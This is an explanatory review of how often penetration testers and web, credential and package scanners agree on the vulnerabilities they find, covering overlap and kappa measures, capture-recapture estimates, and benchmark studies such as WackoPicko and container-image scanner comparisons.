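# How consistently penetration testers and security scanners find the same vulnerabilities

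## What a security test does and how agreement between tests is measured

Security testing means searching a computer system for weaknesses before an attacker finds them. A scanner is a program that automatically checks a system or its components for vulnerabilities. In a penetration test, people with the owner's permission spend a limited time trying to break into a system and then report how they did it. Both methods produce a list of findings. A finding is one vulnerability reported by a tester or tool, whether or not it turns out to be real.

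Two security tests of the same system often produce different lists of vulnerabilities. Suppose a hospital hires two competent firms to test its records system. One reports ten vulnerabilities and the other eight, all of them real, and four appear on both lists. The hospital can see that each firm missed something, because the other firm found it. Had it hired only one, it could not have known. When a test finds nothing, Winder, in *Penetration testing*, gives the usual caution that the tester can never conclude that the network is secure, only that this tester, with this knowledge, found nothing at this moment. A clean report is still good evidence of a sound system if the tester would catch nine vulnerabilities in ten, but it is worth very little if the tester would catch only one in ten, and the buyer can't tell from the report which is the case.

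Nobody has a complete list of a real system's vulnerabilities, so the usual way to judge a security test is to compare it with other tests. Anyone who commissions AI red-teaming, which is adversarial testing of an AI system to find unsafe or insecure behaviour, has the same problem, but conventional security testing has a longer record to learn from.

### Vulnerabilities and the ways of looking for them

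Testers disagree in some cases because they define "vulnerability" differently. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022), which applied four testing techniques to the open-source medical records system OpenMRS, uses the US National Vulnerability Database's definition of a weakness in software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) uses a wider definition, which covers any set of conditions that allows a violation of a security policy, written or unwritten. Under this definition, whether something is a vulnerability can depend on the organisation's policy. Spring gives the example of a DNS server, which translates website names into network addresses. Answering queries from anyone on the internet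 is correct behaviour for a server run as a public service, but a vulnerability in one meant only for the local network. Two testers who assume different policies can therefore disagree about whether to report the same behaviour, without either having made a technical mistake.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's page *CHECK penetration testing* defines a penetration test as a way to gain assurance about a system by attempting to breach some or all of its security with the tools and techniques an adversary might use. A US federal security control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, adds that such a test goes beyond automated scanning and can measure resistance to attack within constraints such as time, resources and skills. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards institute NIST, says that testing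 does not give a comprehensive evaluation of an organisation's security, largely because testers work under time limits that attackers don't have.

Testers also differ in what they get to see. In black-box testing, they have the running system but no source code. In white-box testing, as IEEE's *Penetration Testing* describes it, they have the source code, full documentation and network diagrams. In grey-box testing, they have something in between, such as an ordinary user's account.

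Scanners differ in similar ways. A dynamic scanner sends malformed requests to a running application. In an example from Elder and colleagues, the scanner takes a recorded login and replaces the number that identifies a hospital ward with a line of script, to test whether the application will accept it. A static scanner parses the source code into a tree, without running the program, and searches the tree for patterns that may indicate a vulnerability. A package scanner lists the third-party components in a piece of software and looks each one up in databases of known vulnerabilities. *Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025) compared seven of these scanners. The method largely determines what a test can find. On OpenMRS, two static scanners together found 823 vulnerabilities, and the other three techniques together found only one of these.

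### Where two tests part

A vulnerability has to survive several steps before it reaches a report, and two tests can part at any of them.

Before any testing, the buyer and tester agree on the scope, which covers the machines to attack, whether to attack from inside or outside the network, and how long the test will last. For *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed 54 people in the UK who sell, buy or oversee tests. Interviewees repeatedly said that nobody could define exactly where a vulnerability assessment ends and a penetration test begins, so two buyers who order "a penetration test" may get different services. Some clients also believed that their peers in a government testing scheme deliberately kept the scope narrow because the scheme penalised them for whatever the tests found. According to NIST, a covert test, which the organisation's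 IT staff do not know about, normally exploits the most rudimentary vulnerabilities to get in and leaves many others unidentified.

Testers and scanners given the same scope explore different parts of the target. One of the two dynamic scanners that Elder and colleagues used had a crawler, which follows links to pages the analyst never opened. The other worked only from the pages the analyst had recorded. Human testers also differ in what they cover. The ten professionals in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) found 49 valid vulnerabilities between them but only 3 to 13 each.

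Two testers who reach the same page may try different attacks on it. Of the two dynamic scanners used on OpenMRS, one had rules for 33 types of weakness and the other had rules for 44. Together the rules covered 68 types, so the scanners shared only 9, or about 13% of the total.

Someone then has to judge what the system's response means. Suppose an application accepts a malicious input and stores it in its database, but nobody has yet found a way to make the application run it. Elder and colleagues counted such cases as vulnerabilities because an undiscovered flaw or a later change to the code might let the attack succeed. A tester who reports only what they have exploited would leave them out. Firms vary in whether they exploit the flaws they find. Many of those that Knowles and colleagues interviewed avoided exploitation, for fear of damaging live systems or because the client disliked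 it. Some would type a single apostrophe into a form and infer from a database error that the form was vulnerable.

A false positive is a reported vulnerability that does not exist, and a false negative is a real one that goes unreported. One scanner raised 2,862 alerts on OpenMRS, and researchers rejected 2,597 of them as false positives. A buyer given the raw output of that scan would therefore see a very different list from one given the reviewed output.

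The next step is rating severity, which affects what the list includes as well as its order, because testers tend to drop findings that look trivial. OpenMRS lacked protection against cross-site request forgery, an attack that tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending an unintended request. The static scanners rated the resulting problems high or worse, while a dynamic scanner rated the missing protection low. If the researchers had set their reporting threshold between those two levels, the same weakness would have appeared in the static scanners' lists but not the dynamic scanner's.

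The test ends with a report. Clients told Knowles and colleagues that quality varied enormously, and one complained that reports were often just a scanner's output saved as a PDF. Only nine of the interviewees on the selling side said their reports included a proof of concept, meaning a command or script that demonstrates the vulnerability. Without one, a client comparing two reports may be unable to tell whether differently worded findings describe the same flaw.

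A modest chance of losing a vulnerability at each stage adds up to a large chance of losing it overall. If a vulnerability had an 80% chance of getting through each of these six stages, it would reach the report only about a quarter of the time.

### The same tester again, or a different one

Repeatability is agreement when the same tester or tool tests the same target again. Reproducibility is agreement when different testers or tools test the same target. A tool can have high repeatability but low reproducibility. Static scanners are deterministic, so their repeatability is perfect: each produces the same alerts on every run. Yet the two static scanners found 823 vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, of which only 10 were found by both. A vendor can therefore truthfully promise consistent results even if a rival's product reports almost entirely different vulnerabilities.

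The repeatability of a test depends on what counts as the same target. Churakova and colleagues gave package scanners a container image, which is an application bundled with everything it needs to run, and then gave the same scanners an inventory of that image's components. The scanners reported different lists of vulnerabilities even though the underlying software was the same. Repeatability is hard to measure with human testers because a tester who returns to a system a month later already knows where the problems were, so the second test is not independent of the first.

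NIST recommends a "repeatable and documented" methodology, saying it can bring consistency and structure to testing. "Repeatable" here describes the procedure. Two testers can follow the same planning, execution and analysis phases and still report different findings, so whether a common procedure produces common results has to be measured.

### Counting and comparing findings

Buyers would most like to know a tester's recall, the share of the vulnerabilities known to be present that the tester finds. Measuring recall requires a list of those vulnerabilities. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions one way to create it, which is to plant vulnerabilities deliberately and record the rate at which testers find them, though planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Another way is to use pooled findings, the combined set of distinct valid findings from several tests.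 This overstates the recall of every tester who contributed, because the list omits the vulnerabilities they all missed.

Spring argues that no key can ever be complete. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing that no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about how programs behave. Spring concludes that any modern deployed software always contains more vulnerabilities to find. Whether or not one accepts this for practical purposes, a recall figure can be interpreted only relative to the list of vulnerabilities used to measure it.

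Agreement is easier to compute. The Jaccard index, or overlap, is the number of findings that two tests share divided by the number of distinct findings of either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The agreement score runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Comparing the total number of vulnerabilities each tool reports cannot replace it because, as Churakova and colleagues point out, two tools with similar totals may be reporting entirely different vulnerabilities.

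Two testers can have a low overlap without either having done anything wrong, because each finds only some of the vulnerabilities. If each independently finds half of the vulnerabilities in a system, on average a quarter will be found by both and three quarters by at least one, so their overlap will be about one third. To reach an overlap of two thirds, each would need a recall of 80%.

Measuring agreement requires a rule for deciding when two findings are the same. Churakova and colleagues required the identifiers of both the vulnerability and the affected component to match, which works well for package scanners because public databases supply the identifiers. Findings in a custom application have no such identifiers. Elder and colleagues counted two findings as distinct only if a developer could fix one without fixing the other, a rule they borrowed from the CVE programme, which maintains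 the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Under that rule, 522 valid alerts from one scanner amounted to 12 vulnerabilities. Current work on AI agents has a similar gap between counts, with the 77 successful configurations in *MobileCybench* (2026) leading to only 19 distinct vulnerabilities.

The rule for what counts as one vulnerability can determine how much two tests appear to agree. Suppose a search function has one flaw and appears on three pages. One tester reports all three pages and another reports only one. Their overlap is one third if each affected page counts separately, but complete if the pages count as the single flaw a developer has to fix. Overlap figures from studies that use different rules are therefore not comparable, even if both studies call the result a Jaccard index.

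Cohen's kappa answers a different question, namely how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. It suits tasks where both judge the same fixed set of items, such as sorting alerts into true and false positives. With observed agreement p_o and expected chance agreement p_e,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 is no better than chance. A known problem with kappa is that it can be low even when reviewers agree on nearly everything, as happened in the OpenMRS study. Two reviewers independently judged 693 alerts from a static scanner. One called 12 of them false positives and the other called none false. They agreed on 98.3% of the alerts, but because they judged nearly every alert a true positive, the agreement expected by chance was also 98.3%, and kappa was exactly 0. When a category is rare, a reader needs both numbers, because the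 raw percentage alone can overstate how well reviewers tell good alerts from bad, and kappa alone can make them seem to disagree much more than they did.

### Estimating what both testers missed

Overlap can also serve as evidence about the vulnerabilities that nobody reported. The technique, capture-recapture, comes from wildlife biology. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains it with frogs in a pond: catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a large part of the second batch carries marks, the first catch must have taken in a large part of the pond. For two testers who find n1 and n2 vulnerabilities and share m, the estimated total is

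N = n1 × n2 / m

El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the formula in a way that shows what it assumes. All the vulnerabilities fall into four cells: those found by both testers, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. The count in the last cell is unknown. If the testers are independent, meaning that the first tester finding a vulnerability does not change the second tester's chance of finding it, then the "both" count times the "neither" count equals the product of the two "only one" counts. The "neither" count is therefore the product of the two "only one" counts divided by the "both" count, and adding all four counts gives N.

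The formula can be used even when the testers differ in skill, but it assumes that every vulnerability is equally easy to find. That is a strong assumption when some flaws take a minute to find and others take a week. Geer adds that the population must not change between captures, which for software means that nobody may alter the code between the two tests. *Vulnerability Forecasting* warns that the estimate may have little value when developers change the code quickly.

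Suppose the hospital's system has exactly 20 vulnerabilities, a total the hospital itself cannot know. The first firm finds 10 of them and the second finds 8. The table compares the original outcome, in which the firms have 4 findings in common, with an alternative in which they have 7.

| | 4 shared | 7 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of each firm | 50% and 40% | 50% and 40% |
| Overlap (Jaccard) | 4/14 = 0.29 | 7/11 = 0.64 |
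| Cohen's kappa over all 20 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Pooled findings | 14 | 11 |
| Missed by both firms | 6 | 9 |
| Estimated total, n1 × n2 / m | 20 | 11.4 |

The outcome with 7 shared findings is better by any measure of consistency. Overlap more than doubles, and kappa rises from zero to 0.6. But neither firm has become better at finding vulnerabilities, and the hospital is worse off because it knows of 11 problems instead of 14. It is also likely to be more complacent, since an estimate of about 11 vulnerabilities against 11 pooled findings suggests that the firms have found them all, when 9 remain undiscovered.

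The estimate is correct in the case where kappa is 0 because the formula is based on the two firms' findings being independent. The firms share 4 findings in that case, which is about what chance would produce, since the first firm finds half of all the vulnerabilities and the second firm has 8 findings. Agreement beyond chance raises kappa but makes the estimate too low.

Two firms could share 7 findings if both can detect the same 11 of the 20 vulnerabilities and neither can detect the other 9, perhaps because they run the same scanner or because neither has time to get past the login page. If they search independently among those 11 and find 10 and 8, they will share about 7 (10 × 8 / 11 = 7.3). The estimate of 11.4 is then a fair count of what testers of this kind can find. It can't be used to estimate how many others exist, because vulnerabilities that neither firm can detect don't affect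 the overlap.

Dependence between tests can also reduce overlap. Some of the student teams who tested OpenMRS seem to have divided the system between their members. If the hospital's two firms divided their work this way and shared only 2 findings, overlap would fall to 2/16 and the estimated total would rise to 40, twice the true number. The hospital would learn of 16 vulnerabilities, the most in any of the three cases, even though the agreement score would be the lowest.

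Studies of software inspection, in which people read code or design documents looking for defects, suggest that underestimation is the more common error. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute it to assumptions that software development does not completely satisfy. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found substantial underestimation and no model that was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

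El Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic about using two inspectors. They simulated 48 combinations of inspector ability and defect difficulty and compared six models, some of which allow defects to differ in how easy they are to find. The best was a small-sample correction by Chapman, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which also works when two testers share no findings and the simple formula divides by zero. But they judged the models mainly on whether the estimates led to the right decision about inspecting a document again, and a rough estimate can be good enough for that while still being a poor count. With the hospital's 7 shared findings, Chapman's correction also gives 11.4, so it does not improve that estimate.

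These results come from inspections, and it is an assumption that they also hold for penetration testing. In 2015 Geer knew of nobody who had applied the techniques specifically to undiscovered vulnerabilities, and proposed commissioning three or more independent penetration tests of one target as a start. More testers would help with the statistics, but less so if they all had the same tools and training.

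A related estimate works for a single automated tester, such as a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. *STADS* (2018) treats each new kind of program behaviour as a species and borrows an estimator from ecology. The probability that the next input reveals a new species is roughly the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs so far. If a million inputs have produced five behaviours that occurred only once, the chance that the next input shows something new is about five in a million. When no error has appeared, the same figure gives an upper bound on the probability that one remains undiscovered. This bound is more useful to the buyer of a clean report than a statement that nothing was found. It covers only errors within the fuzzer's search space, so it would not account for the 9 vulnerabilities that were out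 of reach in the hospital's system.

Churakova and colleagues treat high consistency among tools as a sign that the tools are collectively more trustworthy. This is a fairly natural reading for package scanners, which mostly look up components in a database of known vulnerabilities, so two tools that return different answers cannot both be complete and correct. But tools that query the same incomplete database would agree and be wrong together. The inference is even weaker for penetration tests, which are open-ended searches. If two lists of valid findings differ, at least one tester has missed something, but matching lists have an overlap of 1 whether the testers found everything or missed the same things. Distinguishing those two cases requires other evidence, such as planted vulnerabilities or a further test by a different method.

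## Web scanners run against the same application

A web scanner is a dynamic scanner that needs only the address of a running website, and vendors have often marketed such tools as "point-and-click" penetration testing. Researchers have been running web scanners against sites with planted vulnerabilities for more than fifteen years, so each scanner's findings can be compared with the planted vulnerabilities as well as with other scanners' findings.

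### How a web scanner works

*Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010) divides a web scanner into three parts. The crawler starts from one address, follows links, and lists every page and every place where the site accepts input. The attack module sends hostile values to those inputs. The analysis module reads the site's responses and decides whether an attack worked. Tests on a site that Doupé and colleagues built show that two scanners can differ in any of these parts.

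The site's guestbook required both a name and a comment. An attacker could post a script as a comment, and it would run in the browser of everyone who later read the guestbook, a flaw called stored cross-site scripting. On their default settings, the scanners Burp and N-Stalker missed the flaw because their crawlers did not recognise the comment box as part of the form. The scanners submitted only a name, so the site rejected every attack.

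Scanners' attack modules differ in the values they send. Another flaw let visitors read private files on the server, but the site added ".php" to whatever file name it received. An attack worked only if the name ended in a null character, which made the server ignore the added ".php". Four of the eleven scanners in the study found this flaw.

A scanner's analysis module can fail to recognize a successful attack. NTOSpider logged in to the site's administrator account with the user name "admin" and the password "admin" but did not report the vulnerability, apparently because it did not detect that the login had worked. Webinspect planted a working script in a comment on a photograph and did not report that either.

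### The WackoPicko experiment

The test site, WackoPicko, was a working website where users could upload, discuss and buy photos. Doupé and colleagues planted 16 vulnerabilities in it, ten that any visitor could reach and six that required an account. They tested eight commercial and three open-source scanners, and restored the site to the same state before each run.

Each scanner ran with three levels of help. At the default level, it received only the home page's address. At the second, it also received a username and password. At the third, a person browsed to every vulnerable page, uploaded a picture and bought one while the scanner recorded the traffic.

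Eight of the 16 vulnerabilities were not found by any scanner at any level. Some could be reached only through steps that the scanners could not complete. One allowed an attacker to overwrite files on the server through the upload form, but no scanner managed to upload a picture until a person had demonstrated it, and several failed even then. Finding others required some understanding of the site's purpose. For example, a buyer could apply the same discount coupon to an order repeatedly until the price reached zero, but recognizing this as a flaw requires knowing how coupons are supposed to work.

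A group of students with average security skills found 15 of the 16 vulnerabilities, missing only one that let anyone with the right address open the paid-for pictures. Comparing a group of people with a single scanner favors the people somewhat, but even the eleven scanners combined found only 8.

One vulnerability appeared only in Burp's results. The site passed a visitor's input to a command on the server but didn't display the output, so the page didn't show whether an attack had worked. Burp's attack made the server send itself 100 network messages, and Burp reported the flaw because the page then took much longer to load than usual.

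On default settings, the number of false positives ranged from 0 for Milescan to 215 for Webinspect. Milescan's zero is less impressive given that it found only one real vulnerability. Most of the false positives were reports that the server was revealing its internal file paths. In some cases, the scanner had entered a file name into a form and then reported the site's echo of that name as a leak. This many false positives can hide good agreement between scanners. On the same settings, Acunetix found six real vulnerabilities and Webinspect found five of the same six, an overlap of 0.83. Including false positives lowers the overlap to between 0.02 and 0.03.

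Four scanners found six vulnerabilities each, more than any of the others. The table shows the least help each of these four needed to find a vulnerability, with a dash where it failed at all three levels of help.

| Vulnerability | Acunetix | Burp | N-Stalker | Webinspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting in search | default | default | default | default |
| Stored cross-site scripting in guestbook | default | guided | guided | default |
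| Database injection in login form | default | default | guided | default |
| Command injection | – | default | – | – |
| Running an attacker's file | default | – | – | default |
| Reading private files | default | default | default | – |
| Cross-site scripting behind JavaScript | default | – | default | default |
| Cross-site scripting behind Flash | – | guided | guided | guided |

Acunetix and Burp share four of the eight vulnerabilities in the table, an overlap of 0.50. On default settings, they share three of seven, or 0.43. A buyer who ran both with full help would have found every vulnerability that any of the eleven scanners found. The capture-recapture estimate would then have been 6 × 6 / 4 = 9 vulnerabilities in total, implying that only one remained to be found, when eight did. As in the hospital example, the estimate leaves out the flaws that neither tool could reach.

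Doupé and colleagues also ranked the scanners without first deciding how much each vulnerability should count. Scanner A "strictly dominates" scanner B if A found everything B found with no more help, and also found something extra or needed less help with something. Any scoring of the vulnerabilities must then rank A above B. For example, Acunetix strictly dominates AppScan because it found AppScan's five vulnerabilities and one more, all by default.

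Applying the rule to the full results leaves only the four scanners in the table undominated. No tool can dominate Burp, because only Burp found the command injection. N-Stalker neither dominates nor is dominated by any other scanner, because it found an unusual combination of flaws and needed guidance for half of them. The other seven tools were redundant on this site, but the choice among the remaining four depends on which flaws the buyer cares about. Price was little help in choosing, since Burp cost £125 and Webinspect between $6,000 and $30,000.

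### Later tests on known flaws

In 2010, Bau and colleagues published another comparison of eight commercial scanners. They tested the scanners on 2006 releases of Drupal, phpBB and WordPress, which had documented vulnerabilities, and on a site they built themselves. Khalil (2018) reports in *Why Johnny Still Can't Pentest* that the scanners did very well on information leaks and session handling but found only about half of the cross-site scripting and database injection flaws. They rarely detected cross-site request forgery, and their average detection rate across categories was below 50%.

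Khalil then repeated the WackoPicko experiment with newer tools: five open-source scanners and the commercial version of Burp. Every scanner missed the same eight vulnerabilities. Burp found all of the other eight when configured, up from six in 2010. All but one of the scanners created accounts on the site but did not then log in with them. Khalil suspected that they had created the accounts by accident while filling in the registration form with test data.

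Khalil also used two simpler benchmarks. WIVET measures only crawling, with 56 links hidden in different ways. Arachni reached 53 of them, ZAP 44 and Vega 9. WAVSEP makes crawling easy and measures detection. It has 1,220 vulnerable test cases and 40 harmless ones meant to provoke false positives. ZAP did best, finding just under 80% of the vulnerable cases, and the six scanners together found all of them.

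Running enough scanners together finds every vulnerability in WAVSEP but only half of those in WackoPicko, where adding more scanners finds nothing new. The WackoPicko result is probably the better guide to a real site, where a flaw may sit behind a login or a sequence of forms.

### Where web scanners stand now

Websites have become harder to crawl since these experiments because many now build their pages with JavaScript in the visitor's browser. In *SpiderSapien*, Olsson, Eriksson, Doupé and colleagues (2026) tested their own new scanner and six others on nine real open-source applications, including WordPress, Nextcloud and the conference system HotCRP. Each scanner had eight hours per application. Nobody had planted any flaws, so the researchers looked for cross-site scripting and checked each report by hand.

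The widely used scanners ZAP and Wapiti reported no cross-site scripting. The other four existing scanners found 29 distinct vulnerabilities between them, 24 of which YuraScanner found in one application, the online shop osCommerce. The only overlap among those four was one vulnerability that both Black Ostrich and EvoCrawl found. The new scanner, SpiderSapien, uses a language model to help fill in forms. It found 32 vulnerabilities across seven applications and was the only tool to create a task in the project manager Kanboard or review a paper in HotCRP.

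These figures come mostly from single runs and cover one type of flaw. Some of the pairs might also have overlapped if the tools had found more. Still, scanners seem to disagree at least as much on real applications as on WackoPicko.

Other recent work suggests that language models help with crawling. *WebMaze* (2026) tests a way of luring AI-driven scanners into decoy pages. It found that on undefended applications the scanners could reach most of the pages where vulnerabilities could be triggered, though how many they reached varied by scanner and application. Reaching a page is only the first of the three steps, so the result does not show how many vulnerabilities the scanners would report.

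*Sob a Lupa Corporativa Brasileira*, a 2025 paper by Escarrone, da Rosa and colleagues, compared a wider range of tools by running ten scanners against Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable online store. The researchers validated every finding by hand and pooled the results. Recall against that pool ranged from 0.58 for the commercial Tenable scanner to zero, with Burp at 0.15 and ZAP at 0.06. The ten recall figures add up to 1.39, so the average vulnerability appeared in about 1.4 of the ten scans. Since every vulnerability in the pool appeared in at least one scan, roughly six in ten or more must have appeared in exactly one.

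Much of this disagreement concerns observations that many testers would leave out of a report, so it matters less to a buyer worried about serious flaws. On the usual severity scale, 59% of Tenable's findings on the store were rated "None", as were 65% of those from Qualys, the scanner with the second-highest recall. However, no scanner found any flaw rated critical, and only four found any rated high. Escarrone and colleagues also built a second application that loaded its data through JavaScript, and seven of the ten tools failed to find the interface that supplied the data.

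ZAP's ranking varies widely between studies. It led Khalil's WAVSEP results, found 6% of the pooled vulnerabilities on Juice Shop, and reported no cross-site scripting in the SpiderSapien comparison. Yet Zogaj, Ismaili and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Analysis of Unique Web Application Vulnerabilities*, rated it the best of four scanners across 67 web applications. They acknowledge that they do not clearly describe how they validated the findings, so a tool may have ranked higher partly because it reported more. In *Comparison of the effectiveness of tools for testing the security*, ZAP again reported the most vulnerabilities of three scanners, particularly low-risk ones, while Skipfish did better on certain threats.

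### Scanners that look for exposed credentials

Some scanners search only for credentials, meaning passwords and access keys, that developers have left in the code a site sends to browsers. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) ran nine such scanners on 113 applications belonging to one organisation. The answer key, assembled from a search by the language model Claude Opus 4.7 and a manual search by an analyst, contained 194 credentials.

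Together, the nine scanners appear to have missed 43 of the 194 credentials (22%), although Gorijala reports 27. The best scanner, SecretSifter, found 151, and the other eight found no credentials that it had missed. Gorijala's count leaves out 16 credentials that only Claude found, but Claude was not one of the nine scanners.

SecretSifter is Gorijala's own product. The runner-up, TruffleHog, found 71 credentials and the weakest tool found 2. Gorijala took some precautions against bias, such as building the answer key without using SecretSifter's output and giving four rival tools six extra search rules for credential types common in the key. On a subset of 129 credentials, these rules raised TruffleHog's recall from 7.0% to 49.6%.

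With the extra rules, SecretFinder found 63 credentials, all of which were among the 71 that TruffleHog found, for an overlap of 0.89. The shared rules probably explain much of this overlap. The two tools were still not equally usable, since TruffleHog produced 8 false positives and SecretFinder produced 1,402. All four tools with the extra rules also missed all 91 credentials of two types, even though the rules included a pattern for each type. That is hard to explain if the rules worked as intended, and it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact recall figures.

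### How much is configuration, and how much is the tool

Two scans may differ because of the tools themselves or because of how someone set them up. These causes can be roughly separated in the WackoPicko results, because every scanner ran both with and without help. On default settings, the average overlap across all 55 pairs of scanners was 0.33, with pairs that included Grendel-Scan counted as zero because it found nothing. The average rises to 0.60 if we count everything each scanner found at any level of help. Help also raised the average number of vulnerabilities found per scanner from 3.0 to 4.5, and ten of the eleven scanners ended up finding the same three.

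So configuration explains a large part of the disagreement on that site, but with an average overlap of 0.60, differences between the tools still explain a lot of it. The scanners made 33 of the 50 detections on default settings, 5 more when given a password, and the other 12 only after a person had guided them around the site.

Configuration affects some scanners much more than others. In Khalil's tests, Skipfish found 4% of the WAVSEP vulnerabilities with default settings and 62.6% when configured. An earlier study by Suto, which Khalil reviews, found a large improvement for one tool and only moderate improvements for most others. The two studies used different scanners and applications, so their results do not really conflict. A comparison on default settings can therefore rank tools differently from one run after proper setup.

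Even specialists can't always tell whether they have set a scanner up properly. Vega scored 16% on the WIVET crawling benchmark in Khalil's evaluation, but Chen had reported 50%. Khalil tried all of Vega's crawling settings and still could not tell which evaluation had gone wrong. Ordinary development teams have less time for this. In *Integrating DAST in Kanban and CI/CD* (2025), a company moved from ZAP to Burp and needed the vendor's support staff to supply the scripts and settings for scanning as a logged-in user. Until then, scans would have missed the flaws behind the login page, mainly because of the setup rather than the quality of either scanner's attacks.

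Chance also affects what a scanner finds, at least for the newer tools. Olsson and colleagues ran two scanners a second time with the same setup. YuraScanner, which uses a language model to plan tasks on a site, found 24 vulnerabilities in the first run and 11 in the second, with 8 in common, an overlap of 0.30.

SpiderSapien's totals varied much less, at 32 and 31 findings, but the two runs can have shared at most 19 findings, an overlap of at most 0.43. On one application, the first run changed the current user's name, after which the language model classified a form as dangerous and skipped it. The second run reached the form earlier, filled it in and found seven more vulnerabilities there. On another application, SpiderSapien started a software update that broke the site, and found two vulnerabilities where it had previously found five.

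Olsson and colleagues call both scanners "relatively stable" on osCommerce, which seems generous for an overlap of 0.30 between runs of the same scanner. They also note that one extra run is too few for statistical significance. But if the figure is roughly typical, running each of two such scanners once can't show how different the tools are, because an overlap of 0.30 between them would be no lower than the overlap between two runs of one scanner.

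### Whether scanner benchmarks can be trusted

Much of this evidence comes from planted flaws, so the share that scanners miss depends on what the designers chose to plant. If Doupé and colleagues had planted ten more simple script injections, the scanners would have missed much less than half of the flaws. They acknowledge that a single test site is not an exhaustive evaluation, and their figure of eight missed in 16 is not a reliable estimate for websites in general. The reasons for the failures are more likely to apply elsewhere, since real sites also have upload forms, logins and business rules.

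Vendors can also tune their scanners to a public benchmark, so a high score on one may reflect only that tuning. Doupé and colleagues built a new site partly because some scanners might already have been optimised for the well-known ones. Later researchers have often returned to familiar targets, and *Security Testing Framework for Web Applications* (2025) lists earlier comparisons that repeatedly use the same few, chiefly DVWA, WAVSEP and the OWASP Benchmark.

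WackoPicko had been public for eight years when Khalil used it, so developers could have tuned their scanners to it. Any such tuning cannot have gone very far, because every tool still missed the same eight vulnerabilities. Burp's improvement on the other eight is harder to interpret, since either better engineering or tuning to WackoPicko would produce the same result.

Real applications avoid both problems, but researchers can measure only agreement on them, not true recall. The SpiderSapien comparison found very little agreement among existing tools on real applications, which is evidence against the idea that planted flaws have made scanners look more inconsistent than they are. If anything, a benchmark full of textbook flaws is likely to make tools agree more than they would in practice.

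Scoring rules also affect the results. When a scanner found a WAVSEP flaw but gave it the wrong name, such as reporting a database injection as cross-site scripting, Khalil counted it as missed. Khalil thought this was a main reason the scores in this test were well below Chen's. A developer who received the mislabelled report might still have found and fixed the flaw.

*A comprehensive benchmark of web application vulnerability scanners 2024* (2024), by the security company Pentest-Tools.com, compares the company's own scanner with five others on two deliberately vulnerable sites. A vendor testing its own product chooses the targets, configures its competitors' products, and presumably knows its own product best. Because configuration alone can change a score so much, the vendor could get a flattering result without being dishonest.

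Academic authors have a similar interest when they evaluate tools they have built. Olsson and colleagues and Gorijala both tested their own scanners, and in each study that scanner found the most vulnerabilities. The WackoPicko experiment, Khalil's replication and the Juice Shop comparison are more reassuring in this respect because their authors were not testing their own products. However, Khalil received a free Burp licence from its vendor, and Burp came first in the final WackoPicko ranking, three points ahead of the free ZAP.

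## Scanners of software packages and containers

Package scanners look up software components in databases, which is simpler than exploring and attacking a site, as web scanners do. Two package scanners should therefore return much the same list of vulnerabilities for the same software.

Package scanners often report different vulnerabilities for the same container images. Churakova and colleagues ran seven scanners on 48 images from Docker Hub, a public library of container images. The totals ranged from 191 vulnerabilities for Vexy to 18,680 for DepScan. The most similar pair, Trivy and Grype, had an overlap of 0.694, while Vexy had no findings in common with Grype or Snyk. No vulnerability appeared in all seven reports, and even the five tools that agreed most shared only 3.4% of their combined findings.

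### From component to report

A package scanner lists the components, matches their names and versions to those in vulnerability databases, retrieves the matching entries, filters out any it classifies as irrelevant, and writes a report. Different scanners' results can diverge at any of these steps.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) examined 55,444 SBOMs that six tools produced from 3,287 code repositories. Agreement between the tools on which packages were present was as low as 7.84% to 12.77%, depending on the programming language. The tools also agreed poorly with their own earlier versions.

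Much of this disagreement seems to come from the files the tools read. A project file usually names only the components the developers chose directly, often with a range of acceptable versions. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) give the example of gym, a Python library from OpenAI whose project file names 15 components. The tools Syft and Trivy each listed only the 5 with an exact version number. The researchers then generated a lock file, which records the exact version of every component, including those that other components need. From this file, both tools listed the same 32 components. Syft and Trivy also produced identical lists from lock files in every repository tested, across four programming languages, once the researchers had removed a difference in how the tools write Ruby version numbers.

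The next step, matching, is difficult because components have more than one name. The US government's naming scheme, CPE, identifies a product by its vendor, name and version. A newer scheme, purl, identifies a package by its name and the package manager that distributes it. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) explains that translating between package names and CPE names is often ambiguous.

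Two scanners can produce different results from the same advisory. If an advisory says that all versions before 1.4.0 are vulnerable, some tools include the test release 1.4.0-alpha.1 in that range, while others ignore test releases unless the advisory mentions them. Copied code causes a different matching problem because vulnerable code may be inside a component with another name. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) found that scanners handled such copies inconsistently.

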